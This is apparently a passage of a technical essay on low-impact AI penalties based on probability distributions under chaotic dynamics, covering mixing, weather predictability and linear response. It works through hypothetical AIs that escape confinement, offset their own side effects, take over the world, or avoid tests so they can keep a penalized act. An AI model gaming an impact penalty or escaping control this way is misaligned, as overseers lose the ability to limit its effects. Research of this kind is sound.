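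The baker's map, a standard textbook example, shows how a difference can last forever and still become invisible. It acts on a square of dough with sides of length 1. The baker stretches the dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. The horizontal position $x$ of a speck of flour follows the doubling map, which deletes the first binary digit of $x$ at each step. In the baker's map, that digit becomes the first binary digit of the speck's height $y$, and the older digits of $y$ move one place to the right.

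Suppose a speck has the same uncertainty in $x$ and gets the same nudge of $2^{-20}$ as before, but its height $y$ can be anything from 0 to 1. The tenth binary digit of the starting $x$ carries the whole difference between the two worlds. It is always 0 without the nudge, and with the nudge it is 1 about one time in a thousand. The baker never destroys this digit. It moves towards the front of $x$, crosses into $y$ at step 10, and then moves further back in $y$ with each step. With unlimited precision, an observer could detect the 0.001 difference in probability at any later time, but at step 1,000 they would have to measure the height to about 300 decimal places.

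An observer with a coarser instrument would see the difference appear and then vanish. Suppose the observer records only which cell of an 8-by-8 grid the speck is in, which gives the first three binary digits of $x$ and of $y$. The distance between the two distributions over cells is 0 up to step 6, because the tenth digit is still too far back in $x$ to affect the cell. It is 0.001 from step 7 to step 12, and 0 from step 13 onwards.

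A coarse-grained distance can rise over time, but never above the exact distance at the start. That limit may not help in practice, because a large action can put the exact distance near 1. So if a rule uses coarse variables, the AI can't check them only once, just after it acts, and assume that a small distance will stay small.

### Mixing

A system is mixing if this fading happens for every starting cloud of states and every fixed cell. If $\mu$ is the invariant measure, the condition is that for any two events $A$ and $B$,

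$$\mu\bigl(B \cap F^{-n}(A)\bigr) \to \mu(A)\,\mu(B) \quad \text{as } n \to \infty.$$

In other words, of the states that start in $B$, the share in $A$ after $n$ steps approaches $A$'s share of all states as $n$ grows. Under the baker's map, half of any starting strip of dough ends up in the upper half of the square.

Mixing justifies the comparison with climate. The distributions with and without the AI both approach the same probabilities in every cell, so the distance between them on any fixed, finite list of cells goes to 0. This requires each starting distribution to be spread out, since one exactly known state remains one exact state forever. Sensitivity to starting conditions isn't enough, because a system can be chaotic within each of two regions and never cross between them. A nudge that moves such a system from one region to the other has a permanent effect.

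The definition doesn't specify how fast the distributions converge. With the doubling map, the distance reached 0 in one step only because the starting range had a convenient width. If the starting number instead has a probability density of $2x$, so that larger numbers are more likely, its total variation distance from an even spread is 0.25. Each step of the doubling map halves this distance, to 0.125, 0.0625 and so on.

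Santos Gutiérrez and Lucarini describe a practical way to calculate the fading. They divide the range of possible states into boxes and build a Markov matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from each box to each other box in one step. They assume that the system is mixing, which here means that after some number of steps every box is reachable from every other. Any starting distribution over the boxes then converges to the same invariant measure.

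For example, suppose every day is either dry or wet. A dry day is followed by another dry day with probability 0.8, and a wet day by another wet day with probability 0.6. In the long run, two thirds of days are dry. If the AI changes today's chance of a dry day from 0.5 to 0.6, tomorrow's chance changes from 0.60 to 0.64. The AI's effect on the chance of a dry day shrinks from 0.1 to 0.04, and each further day multiplies it by 0.4. After ten days it is about 0.00001.

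The table makes the difference fade even when the exact laws would preserve it, because each step is calculated as if the system could be anywhere in its current box. This discards the system's position within the box, and in the baker's map the evidence of the nudge ends up in that position. A modeller who uses such a table is therefore assuming that nobody will ever use those fine details.

### How a long list of variables restores the difference

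Coarse-graining hides the AI's effect only if the list of variables is short enough. Suppose $N$ independent variables are normally distributed, and the AI shifts each by 0.001 standard deviations. For a single variable, this is negligible. If a town's daily temperatures have a standard deviation of five degrees, the shift is 0.005 degrees.

But small shifts add up faster than random variation does. The sum of the $N$ variables moves by $0.001N$ standard deviations of a single variable, while the standard deviation of the sum grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. The sum therefore moves by $0.001\sqrt{N}$ of its own standard deviations. The event whose probability changes most is that the sum exceeds the midpoint between its two averages, which gives

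$$TV = 2\,\Phi\bigl(0.0005\sqrt{N}\bigr) - 1,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| Number of variables | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 1 million | 0.38 |
| 10 million | 0.89 |
| 100 million | 0.9999994 |

Armstrong and Levinstein want a list of millions or billions of variables. A list that long made a catastrophe look tiny under their own measure, and it makes a trivial disturbance look like a catastrophe under total variation distance. The distance of nearly 1 is correct, because someone who added up 100 million readings could tell whether the AI had run. But they could detect the AI without being harmed by it.

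The calculation assumes that the variables are independent, and shared uncertainty can make the distance much smaller. Suppose that all the variables also rise and fall together, with a standard deviation of 0.1, as the temperatures in neighbouring towns might. An equal shift of 0.001 in every variable is then hard to tell from this common movement, and the distance never exceeds 0.004, however many variables there are. But if the AI raises half of the variables and lowers the other half, subtracting one half from the other removes the common movement and reveals the shift.

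One remedy is to compare each variable's probabilities separately. The AI in the table would then score 0.0004 on every variable and pass. However, this comparison doesn't detect changes in how the variables are related. A compromise is to also compare the probabilities of important combinations chosen in advance, such as the total rainfall over a country.

### The sneeze and the hurricane

In 2012, three people commenting on Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, which presented an early version of the coarse-grained penalty, argued about whether chaos really protects the distributional rule. Armstrong had already specified that the AI must estimate each probability before subtracting, and had used a hurricane to explain why. Yudkowsky still predicted that such an AI would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its own butterfly effects and force the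 world back towards the path it would otherwise have taken.

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, disagreed. The penalty uses the AI's own beliefs, and shuffling electrons one way rather than another hardly changes the probability the AI gives to any particular claim about the world. He thought the argument would also work for real probabilities, if there are any. Many chaotic systems that receive enough random input settle into a distribution that one more disturbance doesn't change.

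Yudkowsky answered with a story in which someone asks an AI whether a computer program ever halts, and the AI replies that it does. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realizes this, escapes its confinement and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano replied that the sneeze may help to cause or prevent a hurricane without changing its probability. He suggested thinking of the hurricane as the XOR of a million events, at least one of them random. The XOR of a set of yes-or-no events is true when an odd number of them happen, so reversing any one event always reverses the result. If the events are independent and event $i$ has probability $p_i$, then

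$$P(\text{odd number}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 - \prod_i (1 - 2p_i)\Bigr).$$

Suppose the AI can predict each of 1,000 such events with 99 per cent confidence. Each factor in the product is then 0.98 or −0.98, so the product has a size of $0.98^{1000}$, or 1.7 billionths. The AI's probability of a hurricane differs from one half by half that amount. A sneeze adds one more event, which reverses the sign of the difference. The sneeze therefore determines whether Florida has a hurricane but changes the AI's probability by only 1.7 billionths. With 100 events the change would be 0.13, and with ten it would be 0.82.

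The pseudonymous commenter wedrifid objected that this background probability exists only in our ignorance. In Yudkowsky's story, the laws of physics produce a hurricane if the person doesn't sneeze and none if the person does. Christiano answered that learning about one event matters only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid replied that the requirement is some information about every one of them. In the formula, a single fair coin among the events makes the whole product 0, so wedrifid is right about the requirement. But the effect shrinks exponentially with the number of events that the AI can't predict almost perfectly, which supports Christiano on its size.

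Christiano also extended the argument to a world with no randomness, using Yao's XOR lemma, a theorem in computer science. Roughly, if no computer of a given size can reliably predict the answer to a certain kind of yes-or-no question, then a somewhat smaller computer can hardly do better than chance at predicting the XOR of many such answers, which is whether an odd number of them are yes. An AI of limited power would then face the same near-even odds even though the outcome was already fixed.

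XOR is an extreme model because changing any single input always reverses the outcome. Christiano held that his argument needed only an outcome sensitive enough to many inputs, which is plausible for a hurricane months away. It is less plausible where inputs add up, as in an election. If 1,000 people each vote by tossing a fair coin and one more person casts the deciding vote in a tie, that person's vote changes the probability of the result by 0.025, the chance that the others split evenly. If the outcome were instead the XOR of all 1,001 votes, the change would be exactly 0.

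Wedrifid then proposed a case in which chaos could not hide the effects of the AI's choice. The question about the computer program is equivalent to a mathematical theorem that physicists will need to develop a new source of energy. The AI can foresee that answering will transform the world in one of a few ways, and that refusing may be worse because it reveals that the answer is important. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and argued that a single predictable butterfly effect is enough to defeat the reply. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI's answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner, and the AI goes to great lengths to reunite them.

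By this point Christiano was using "butterfly effect" to mean effects that chaos makes unpredictable, and his argument about those stands. Yudkowsky and wedrifid were using it to mean any unintended effect, including ones the AI can foresee. The distributional rule counts a foreseeable breakup as a change in probabilities, as it should. But the AI may score higher by offsetting the change than by avoiding it. Suppose the answer is worth 1 point, the breakup carries a penalty of 0.4, and reuniting the couple would reduce the penalty to 0.1. Answering and then interfering scores 0.9, compared with 0.6 for answering alone and 0 for doing nothing.

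Christiano defended the penalty by pointing out that the AI can always do nothing. If the task can earn at most 1 point, the AI will never accept a penalty above 1, so the penalty for nanotechnology only has to be at least 1. He sketched a case in which this would be fairly easy. The penalty covers only the world outside a sealed box during one hour. After half an hour the operators destroy everything in the box except the stored answer, which they read when the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked whether this was any different from giving the AI goals that end after an hour, limiting the length of its answer and blowing up the computer. Christiano replied that he was only defending the idea against the objection from butterfly effects. He was sceptical that any measure of impact would let an AI do useful work.

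Armstrong proposed penalizing the AI for the largest deviation at any moment, so that it couldn't cause a disturbance and reduce the penalty by undoing it later. In the example, reuniting the couple a week after the breakup would no longer reduce the penalty, but preventing the breakup in advance still would.

He also wanted the variables to be so chaotic that nobody can predict how a small disturbance will change them, yet respond predictably to a large one, such as an AI taking over the world. He called this "a tall order" but thought that a list of a million or more such variables might work. If the penalty is total variation distance and there are a million independent variables, keeping the distance below 0.01 requires small disturbances to fade until the AI's shift in each variable is less than about 0.000025 standard deviations.

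## Deciding whose probabilities count

The formulas above all take two sets of probabilities as given, one for the world with the AI and one for the world without it. But an AI, a weather service and a climatologist can assign different probabilities to the effects of the same act, so the rule has to specify whose probabilities it uses.

Five kinds of probability could count. The AI's own credences are its degrees of belief. A reference predictor is a separate forecasting program that the rule's designers choose in advance and the AI can't alter. Physical chance is the probability that the laws of nature give an outcome, starting from the exact state of the world. Long-run frequency is how often the outcome happens over many years. The spread of an ensemble is the share of simulated runs in which the outcome happens.

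### One act, five answers

Suppose rain is close to forming over a town, and an AI that runs a nearby data centre could release a whole day's waste heat in one evening. The town will get rain tomorrow if the AI does this and will stay dry if it doesn't. A year from tomorrow, after the disturbance has spread through the atmosphere, the town will stay dry if the AI released the heat and get rain if it didn't. It rains there on that date in 30 per cent of years.

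The AI has good instruments on its roof. It gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.2 without the release and 0.9 with it. The reference predictor uses only public observations, and gives 0.4 without the release and 0.6 with it. For rain a year from tomorrow, both give 0.3 with or without the release.

| Whose probabilities | Change in the chance of rain tomorrow | Change a year from tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
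| The AI's credences | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reference predictor | 0.2 | 0 |
| Physical chance, deterministic laws | 1 | 1 |
| Physical chance, laws with some randomness | close to 1 | close to 0 |
| Long-run frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble | depends on the starting states | 0, unless they are all identical |

If the rule forbids any change in probability above 0.5, it forbids the AI to release the heat under the AI's own credences but allows it under the reference predictor's. Under deterministic physical chance, the rule forbids the release twice over and would forbid almost anything else too. Physical chance with some randomness works better, because the effects of tiny random events grow like any other disturbance, and after some months rain is about as likely with the release as without it. Nobody can calculate either kind of chance for a real town.

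Judging an AI's impact by long-run frequency permits far too much. Thirty Junes contain 900 days, so one extra wet day changes the frequency of rain in June by about 0.001. An AI could ruin any particular day with rain and be judged to have had almost no impact.

The ensemble row has no single number because the result depends on how widely someone chooses to scatter the starting states. If they differ by no more than the errors in the AI's rooftop instruments, the ensemble gives roughly the AI's 0.7. If they differ by as much as the errors in public observations, it gives roughly 0.2. If they are scattered over the whole attractor, most of them are far from producing rain, and the ensemble gives a probability close to 0.

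Climate scientists face a version of this choice when they define climate. Werndl (2016), in *On defining climate and climate change*, sets five tests for a definition: it should be empirically applicable, classify different climates correctly, not depend on our knowledge, cover the past, present and future, and be mathematically well defined. Some of the definitions Werndl examines are distributions over time and others are distributions over an ensemble. These two kinds correspond to the last two candidates here.

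A distribution over time is easy to estimate from records, but it becomes misleading when conditions change. If it rained on 20 per cent of June days before a regional change and on 40 per cent afterwards, a record covering both periods equally gives 30 per cent, which describes neither. Requiring constant conditions doesn't help much, since the Earth never has them. Werndl favours a distribution over time within a regime, a period whose conditions vary in a settled way.

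An ensemble can give a probability for a single date, even while conditions are changing. *The Theory of Parallel Climate Realizations* (Tél, Bódai and colleagues, 2019) describes many replicas of the Earth that obey the same physical laws and don't interact, with our Earth as one of them. A distributional rule would compare two such collections, one with the AI running on every replica and one without. But the replicas have to come from a model, and two research groups that start the same model differently may get different probabilities for next week's weather. Their probabilities for a year ahead should match if the atmosphere is mixing, except for any effect of starting differences that persist in the slower ocean.

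### What happens with a perfect predictor

Better knowledge makes a distributional rule stricter, and perfect knowledge turns it into the exact-state rule. Suppose the laws are deterministic and the AI knows that the outside world will be in state $x$ if it acts and state $y$ if it doesn't. Each distribution then puts all its probability on a single state, so

$$TV = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = y, \\ 1 & \text{if } x \neq y. \end{cases}$$

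The only way to keep this distance small is to leave every outside variable exactly as it would have been. Coarse-graining relaxes this requirement only slightly, because the distance is still 1 whenever the two worlds end up in different cells, and differences in next year's weather would certainly put them in different cells.

If the predictor is very good but imperfect, the rule is close to the exact-state rule while the predictor can forecast a disturbance's effects, and does not count the disturbance after that, as in the doubling-map example.

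### Armstrong's assumption that the AI "can't unravel chaos"

In 2013 Armstrong built a thought experiment on the premise that an AI "can't unravel chaos", by which he meant that it can't solve chaotic equations correctly and in numbers.

Armstrong's setup has two AIs in a box. The master AI's only way to affect anything is to write the program for the second AI, the disciple. After half an hour, a random device outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. On a 1, the disciple receives the program and starts up, with tools it could use to make a paperclip or take over the universe. On a 0, nothing happens. Half an hour later, an antimatter bomb destroys everything in the box. A large, chaotically moving cloud of antimatter gas surrounds the box and is meant to scramble small traces of what happened inside. Armstrong assumed that the disciple could get through the cloud if it tried.

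The master gets 1 point if the disciple makes at least one paperclip. It pays a penalty for the difference between the futures it expects after a 1 and after a 0. If $X$ is the device's output and $w$ is a possible history of the world from two hours after the start, the penalty adds up

$$\bigl| P(w \mid X = 1) - P(w \mid X = 0) \bigr|$$

over all $w$, with some choice of weights. A master that can't unravel chaos expects the same future whether or not the box once held a paperclip, so the penalty for a paperclip is 0. The penalty for a disciple that escapes is large.

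Armstrong then considered a master cleverer than its designers thought. It could partly trace the paperclip's effects through the gas, so its penalty would rise above 0 and doing nothing would become more attractive. He regarded this as a safety feature. Suppose the designers multiply the summed difference by 1,000. A master that foresees a difference of 0.0005 would lose half a point and gain one, so it still makes the paperclip. A cleverer master that foresees a difference of 0.002 would lose two points, so it writes no program at all.

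This stops working once the master predicts well enough, because the random device is also a physical object. Even if the master writes nothing, the device ends up in one of two slightly different states, and the difference spreads through the gas. Suppose this difference disturbs the gas a billion times less than making a paperclip does. A master that can trace the paperclip's effects but not the device's will do nothing, as Armstrong hoped. But a master whose predictions are another billion times more accurate can trace both. It expects the device's two states to lead to completely different futures whatever it writes, so it incurs the same maximum penalty for idling, making a paperclip or taking over the universe, and the penalty no longer restrains it.

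Armstrong's claim therefore depends on how well a master could ever predict. If physics limits prediction, no master will ever be clever enough to reach the second stage.

### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that some fluids with motion on many scales can be forecast only up to a fixed time ahead, however small the initial errors, and he investigated the idea with a simplified model of two-dimensional flow. This is the stronger butterfly effect that Palmer described.

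A short sum shows how a limit like this can arise. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from weather systems half the size of the largest ones to the largest ones. Smaller eddies turn over faster, and in a standard theory of turbulence each halving of size multiplies the time by about 0.63. An error that starts in infinitely small eddies then reaches the largest systems after

$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}.$$

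The four largest steps account for 11.4 days. Perfect observation of everything smaller would add only another 2.1.

The familiar two-week limit is older than this argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim also cite criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model lacks processes that matter in the real atmosphere. Later simulations suggest a slightly longer limit. In some, errors stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

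Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, looked directly for the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast. They ran ICON, a conventional model that solves the equations of physics, from starting states that differed by the full uncertainty in today's observations, and then by ever smaller fractions of it, down to a thousandth. Each reduction lengthened the forecast at a steady rate until the differences were about a tenth of today's uncertainty. After that the gains dwindled, and the forecast never lasted more than about 12 or 13 days. The exact number depends on when a forecast is considered useless. Selz and Craig put that point where the spread between runs reached a quarter of its eventual size.

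Vonich and Hakim's own experiment supports the opposite conclusion. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, to adjust the starting state until the forecast matched what had happened. This cut the ten-day forecast error by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of forecasts, fitted over 32 days, some skill remained until day 33. They suggest that errors in small eddies may affect large weather systems only weakly.

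No forecaster could have made these predictions, because finding the starting states required knowing the outcome. The adjustments may also have corrected GraphCast's own mistakes, not just errors in the observations. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports a similar improvement from adjusting GraphCast and leaving the starting state alone. The 33-day result is therefore weak evidence about how predictable the atmosphere is, though it makes it harder to treat the two-week limit as settled.

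An AI couldn't predict rain a year ahead even if Lorenz's ceiling didn't exist. Suppose errors double only every five days, as in Charney's model. A year contains 73 doublings, which multiply an error by about $10^{22}$. To keep the final error below ten degrees, the AI would have to know today's temperatures to within $10^{-21}$ of a degree. If errors double every day, which is closer to what Selz and Craig saw in all their models once the early growth was over, the factor is about $10^{110}$. So however intelligent an AI is, its credences about the weather on a given day next year will match the climate's frequencies.

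The range from a week to a month or two is less settled, and forecasts there are improving. AI Impacts wrote in 2023 that predicting the weather more than ten days out is impossible. On 4 December 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts announced experimental machine-learning forecasts up to six weeks ahead, in *AIFS-SUBS*. Forecasts at that range usually give the odds of a warm or wet week, not the weather on a particular day, but an AI's act could still change those odds. A rule that ignored everything after day ten would miss such changes.

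Each outside variable also has its own prediction horizon. AI Impacts estimates that where networks of neurons are chaotic, small differences grow about 2.7-fold in less than a second. The chaotic activity in even a perfect copy of someone's brain would therefore soon stop matching the original's. Plenty of human behaviour is still predictable, because not every part of the brain is chaotic and some of the chaos has stable statistics. An AI might be able to predict how someone will vote even if it can't predict their next stray thought.

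### Weather models as reference predictors

A machine-learning weather model can forecast accurately and still be wrong about what a tiny disturbance does. This may make it a poor reference predictor, even though it is fast and easy to freeze at one version.

Selz and Craig tested six of these models by running them from initial states that differed by a thousandth of the current uncertainty. In the most detailed ICON runs, the energy in the differences between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. None of the machine-learning models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast early growth, and behaved as if better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. The fast growth in others came from numerical noise, which vanished in two models when Selz and Craig moved the calculation from a graphics chip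 to an ordinary processor.

Newer models have a similar problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent ones correctly show errors spreading to larger scales but have difficulty reproducing the errors' rapid initial growth.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the models' missing butterfly effect on training data that leave out small and fast motions. Models trained on such data learn how small motions usually affect large ones, but not how quickly errors in the small ones grow. This seems to be part of why they forecast so well. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward one hour at a time came much closer to showing the butterfly effect than the 24-hour version did. But its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour version.

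The missing butterfly effect does limited damage to a distributional rule if the predictor starts from a realistic range of states. Selz and Craig found no sign that it harms ordinary forecasts, where the uncertainty in the observations is far larger than a butterfly-sized disturbance. It would be a mistake to run the model once with the AI's act and once without it, from a single starting state, and treat the difference as the AI's impact. With some of these models, the size of that difference would depend on the type of chip used to run them.

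### Putting the air where the AI likes

*Low impact* uses the term "chaotic permissiveness" for the earlier worry that an AI would be penalized no more for deliberately causing a hurricane than for causing a stray breeze. Another of its examples is an AI that destroys a target with lightning.

If the rule uses the AI's own credences, it penalizes the aimed lightning strike just as it penalized the aimed hurricane. Suppose the chance of lightning striking a certain building today is one in a million, and the AI has a plan to cause a strike that it thinks has a 0.9 chance of working. Its probability for a strike rises to 0.9, and the rule penalizes the difference. An AI can't aim at an outcome without expecting to make it more likely, so any deliberate effect on an outside variable shows up in its credences.

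A reference predictor gives no such guarantee. If the AI's model of storms is better than the predictor's, the predictor may represent the AI's actions only as machinery switching on and off, and leave the probability of a strike at one in a million. Chaotic permissiveness then returns in full. The rule's designers could add the AI's goal and its success rate at similar tasks to the predictor's inputs, which would raise the predictor's probability to about 0.9 as well. But this requires knowing the AI's goals, and if the designers could reliably identify those, they would need the rule less.

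### Poison with unknown victims

The harder objection in *Low impact* is that a rule about foreseeable effects might permit a poisoning whose victims are unknown. Werndl raises a similar concern in requiring that a definition of climate not depend on our knowledge.

Suppose a city has a million people, of whom about 10,000 die in an ordinary year, and an AI releases a poison that will kill 100 more at random. Each resident's risk of dying rises by 0.0001. If the rule is applied to each resident separately and ignores changes in risk below 0.001, it permits the release, even though the expected number of deaths in the city rises by 100.

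Adding the city's total deaths to the list of outside variables is not quite enough. If deaths are roughly independent, the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 100, so 100 extra deaths give a total variation distance of 0.38. A poison that kills one person gives a distance of 0.004, which a rule would probably allow even though the expected number of deaths rises by one. So the rule should count the expected number of deaths directly, and do the same for at least any harm as serious as death.

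This deals with an AI that doesn't know whom the poison will kill, but not with one that doesn't know the substance is poisonous. If the AI has never considered that possibility, its expected number of victims is zero, and it has done nothing wrong under its own credences.

### When it pays not to know

An AI might even choose to remain uncertain. Suppose it can earn 1 point by using a new solvent, which it thinks has a 0.005 chance of being deadly, and a free test would show whether it is. If the rule forbids any act that raises the chance of a poisoning by more than 0.01, the AI can skip the test, use the solvent and earn its point. If it runs the test, there is a 0.005 chance that it will have to stop, so it earns 0.995 points on average, slightly less than if it skips the test.

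A penalty proportional to the probability reverses this. If the penalty is $\mu$ times the rise in the chance of a poisoning, using the untested solvent scores $1 - 0.005\mu$. If $\mu$ is above 1, the AI would give up its point rather than knowingly poison someone, so testing first scores 0.995. With $\mu$ at 100, those scores are 0.5 and 0.995. Any penalty heavy enough to prevent a known poisoning therefore also makes it worthwhile to run a test that doesn't itself lower the score, though perhaps not one that does.

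Even a proportional penalty can reward ignorance when the effect might go either way. Suppose an act will either raise or lower the chance of a flood by 0.4, and the AI thinks the two are equally likely. Its expected change is zero, so it pays nothing. If it finds out which is true, it pays for a change of 0.4 in either case. In general, if $\Delta$ is the change that the AI would discover,

$$\bigl| \mathbb{E}[\Delta] \bigr| \le \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|,$$

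so for any given act, learning more can raise the expected penalty but never lower it. Information pays only when it helps the AI choose a different act, as with the solvent.

Armstrong's master AI has this incentive too. It scores 1 if it leaves the equations unsolved, but if it traces the paperclip's effects through the gas, it ends up doing nothing and scores 0. Armstrong assumed that the master couldn't directly alter the part of itself that estimates probabilities, but it can decide not to do a calculation without altering that part.

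In that case the ignorance seems harmless, and perhaps even desirable. An AI that never works out which towns its paperclip will bring storms to can't choose among them, and as far as anyone can tell, each town's chance of a storm is unchanged. Ignorance about the solvent is different, because a poison only does harm and a cheap test would have revealed it.

A partial remedy is to calculate the change in probability under both the AI's credences and a reference predictor, and penalize the larger change. An AI would then gain nothing by avoiding the toxicology literature if the predictor uses it, and an AI that knows exactly where the lightning will strike would be penalized even if the predictor is weak. But if nobody has tested a substance, both calculations may miss its effects. For those cases, the rule could use the probabilities that the AI would have after a required set of tests, much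 as courts in negligence cases ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Someone then has to list the tests for each kind of act, and an AI that invents a new solvent may also need a test that isn't on the list.

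## Telling a one-off nudge from a lasting change in conditions

When a data centre starts up, its fans stir the air around the building, which is a one-off nudge. The machines also heat the air for as long as they run, which is a lasting forcing. A running AI does both, and the comparison with climate justifies ignoring only the nudge.

An invariant measure depends on a system's law of motion, not on its current state. A nudge changes the state but not the law $F$, so every invariant measure stays the same, however large the nudge. The system also returns to its old frequencies, unless the nudge has pushed it into a region it can't leave. A forcing replaces $F$ with a slightly different law, which generally has a different invariant measure.

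In the earlier example of dry and wet days, two thirds of days are dry in the long run, and 40 per cent of any change in the chance of a dry day carries over to the next day. If an AI raises that chance by 0.01 once, the effect is 0.004 the next day, 0.0016 the day after, and soon negligible. If the AI adds 0.01 every day, each day's increase also includes 0.004 from the previous day's change, 0.0016 from the one before, and so on. The total approaches 0.01/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.0167, which raises the long-run share of dry days from 66.7 to 68.3 per cent.

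If the AI stops after a month, the effect shrinks to about two millionths within ten days. The month of pushes should count under a rule based on that month's statistics, but it can be treated as a nudge under a rule based on the next decade's. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to choose the period.

### Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, defined climate as the statistics of the atmosphere over a long but finite period, and separated two ways of predicting it. A prediction of the first kind concerns how those statistics will change as time passes, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. A prediction of the second kind concerns how they would differ under other conditions. Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. (Some later writers use the first term more broadly. In *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*,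 it covers forecasts that start from an observed state.)

Applying a distributional rule to a nudge requires only a prediction of the first kind, which estimates how far the nudge shifts the odds for next week or next winter and when the shift fades. Applying the rule to a forcing also requires a prediction of the second kind, which compares the long-run statistics with and without the AI running.

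Lorenz noticed that the easier a climate is to predict in the first sense, the harder it is to predict in the second. If this year's sea temperatures influence next year's weather, one simulated year is a poor sample of the long run, so a simulation has to run for longer than that influence lasts. Lorenz suggested holding the sea temperatures fixed as a shortcut, unless the forcing works by changing them.

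### How a long-run average responds to a small forcing

Let $A$ be an outside variable, such as the temperature in Dallas. Let $f_0$ be the law of motion without the AI and $f_\varepsilon$ the law with a forcing of strength $\varepsilon$. Write $\langle A\rangle_\varepsilon$ for the long-run average of $A$ under $f_\varepsilon$. As Gottwald, Wormell and Wouters (2016), in *On spurious detection of linear response and misuse of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem*, define it, a system has linear response if this average has a derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$. For a small forcing, the average is then

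$$\langle A\rangle_\varepsilon \approx \langle A\rangle_0 + \varepsilon\,\langle A\rangle_0',$$

so half the forcing causes half the change. The derivative $\langle A\rangle_0'$ tells the writer of a rule how much forcing to allow.

The mathematical physicist David Ruelle found a formula for it. His informal derivation, in Ruelle (2009), *A review of linear response theory for general differentiable dynamical systems*, treats a forcing as a small push at every step:

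$$f_\varepsilon(x) = f_0(x) + \varepsilon X(f_0(x)),$$

where $X(y)$ is the direction and relative size of the push on a state that has just landed at $y$.

Consider a push that happened $n$ steps ago, when the system was at $x$. It moved the state by $\varepsilon X(x)$. Without the push, the value of $A$ today would be $A(f_0^n(x))$, where $f_0^n$ means $n$ applications of the law. The gradient of that value, $\nabla(A\circ f_0^n)(x)$, is the amount by which it changes for each unit that we move $x$. Multiplying the gradient by the displacement gives the effect of the old push on $A$ today. We don't know where the system was $n$ steps ago, so we average over the physical measure of the undisturbed system. Then we add up the effects of all the past pushes and divide by $\varepsilon$:

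$$\langle A\rangle_0' = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \bigl\langle X\cdot\nabla(A\circ f_0^n)\bigr\rangle_0.$$

The term with $n = 0$ is the effect of the latest push, the term with $n = 1$ is the remaining effect of the push before it, and so on. The sum has no terms for future pushes because they can't affect today. The dry days' total of 0.0167 came from a sum of the same form.

In a chaotic system the gradients grow exponentially with $n$, so it is not obvious that this sum is finite. Ruelle points out that the informal derivation swaps a limit and an infinite sum without a good justification. He proved the formula for uniformly hyperbolic systems, called Axiom A systems when they meet a further technical condition. In these systems, small displacements at every point of the attractor split into a part that grows and a part that shrinks, each at no less than some fixed exponential rate, except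 for displacements along the trajectory itself. The effect of a push in a shrinking direction dies out. A push in a growing direction changes each trajectory more and more, but the changes to different trajectories cancel in the average because the physical measure is smooth in the growing directions. The proof also requires $A$ to vary smoothly with the state.

Few real systems are known to satisfy these conditions, and nobody has shown that the atmosphere does. Climate scientists rely instead on the "chaotic hypothesis" of the physicists Giovanni Gallavotti and Eddie Cohen. *Edge States in the Climate System* (Lucarini and Bódai, 2018) explains it as the assumption that a large, sufficiently chaotic system is very hard to distinguish from an Axiom A system if we look only at large-scale quantities. The paper reports good climate predictions from linear response theory, including where the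 changes occur. *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems* (Wormell and Gottwald, 2018) finds that large-scale variables can respond linearly even when the small parts that drive them do not. Some systems have no linear response, and a climate near a tipping point may be one of them.

### An example with a slope of −π

Gottwald and colleagues apply the formula to the doubling map with a small forcing:

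$$f_\varepsilon(x) = 2x + \varepsilon\sin(4\pi x) \pmod 1.$$

Doubling takes $x$ to $y = 2x$. Since $\sin(4\pi x) = \sin(2\pi y)$, the push is $X(y) = \sin(2\pi y)$. It moves numbers between 0 and 1/2 up and numbers between 1/2 and 1 down, so every push is towards 1/2.

The outside variable is $A(x) = \cos(2\pi x)$, which is 1 at $x = 0$ and −1 at $x = 1/2$. Without the forcing, the numbers are evenly spread and $A$ averages 0. The forcing crowds them slightly towards $1/2$, so the average should fall.

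After $n$ steps of the undisturbed map, $x$ has become $2^n x$. The gradient of $\cos(2\pi 2^n x)$ is $-2\pi 2^n\sin(2\pi 2^n x)$, and the term for a push $n$ steps ago is

$$-2\pi\,2^n\int_0^1 \sin(2\pi x)\,\sin(2\pi 2^n x)\,dx.$$

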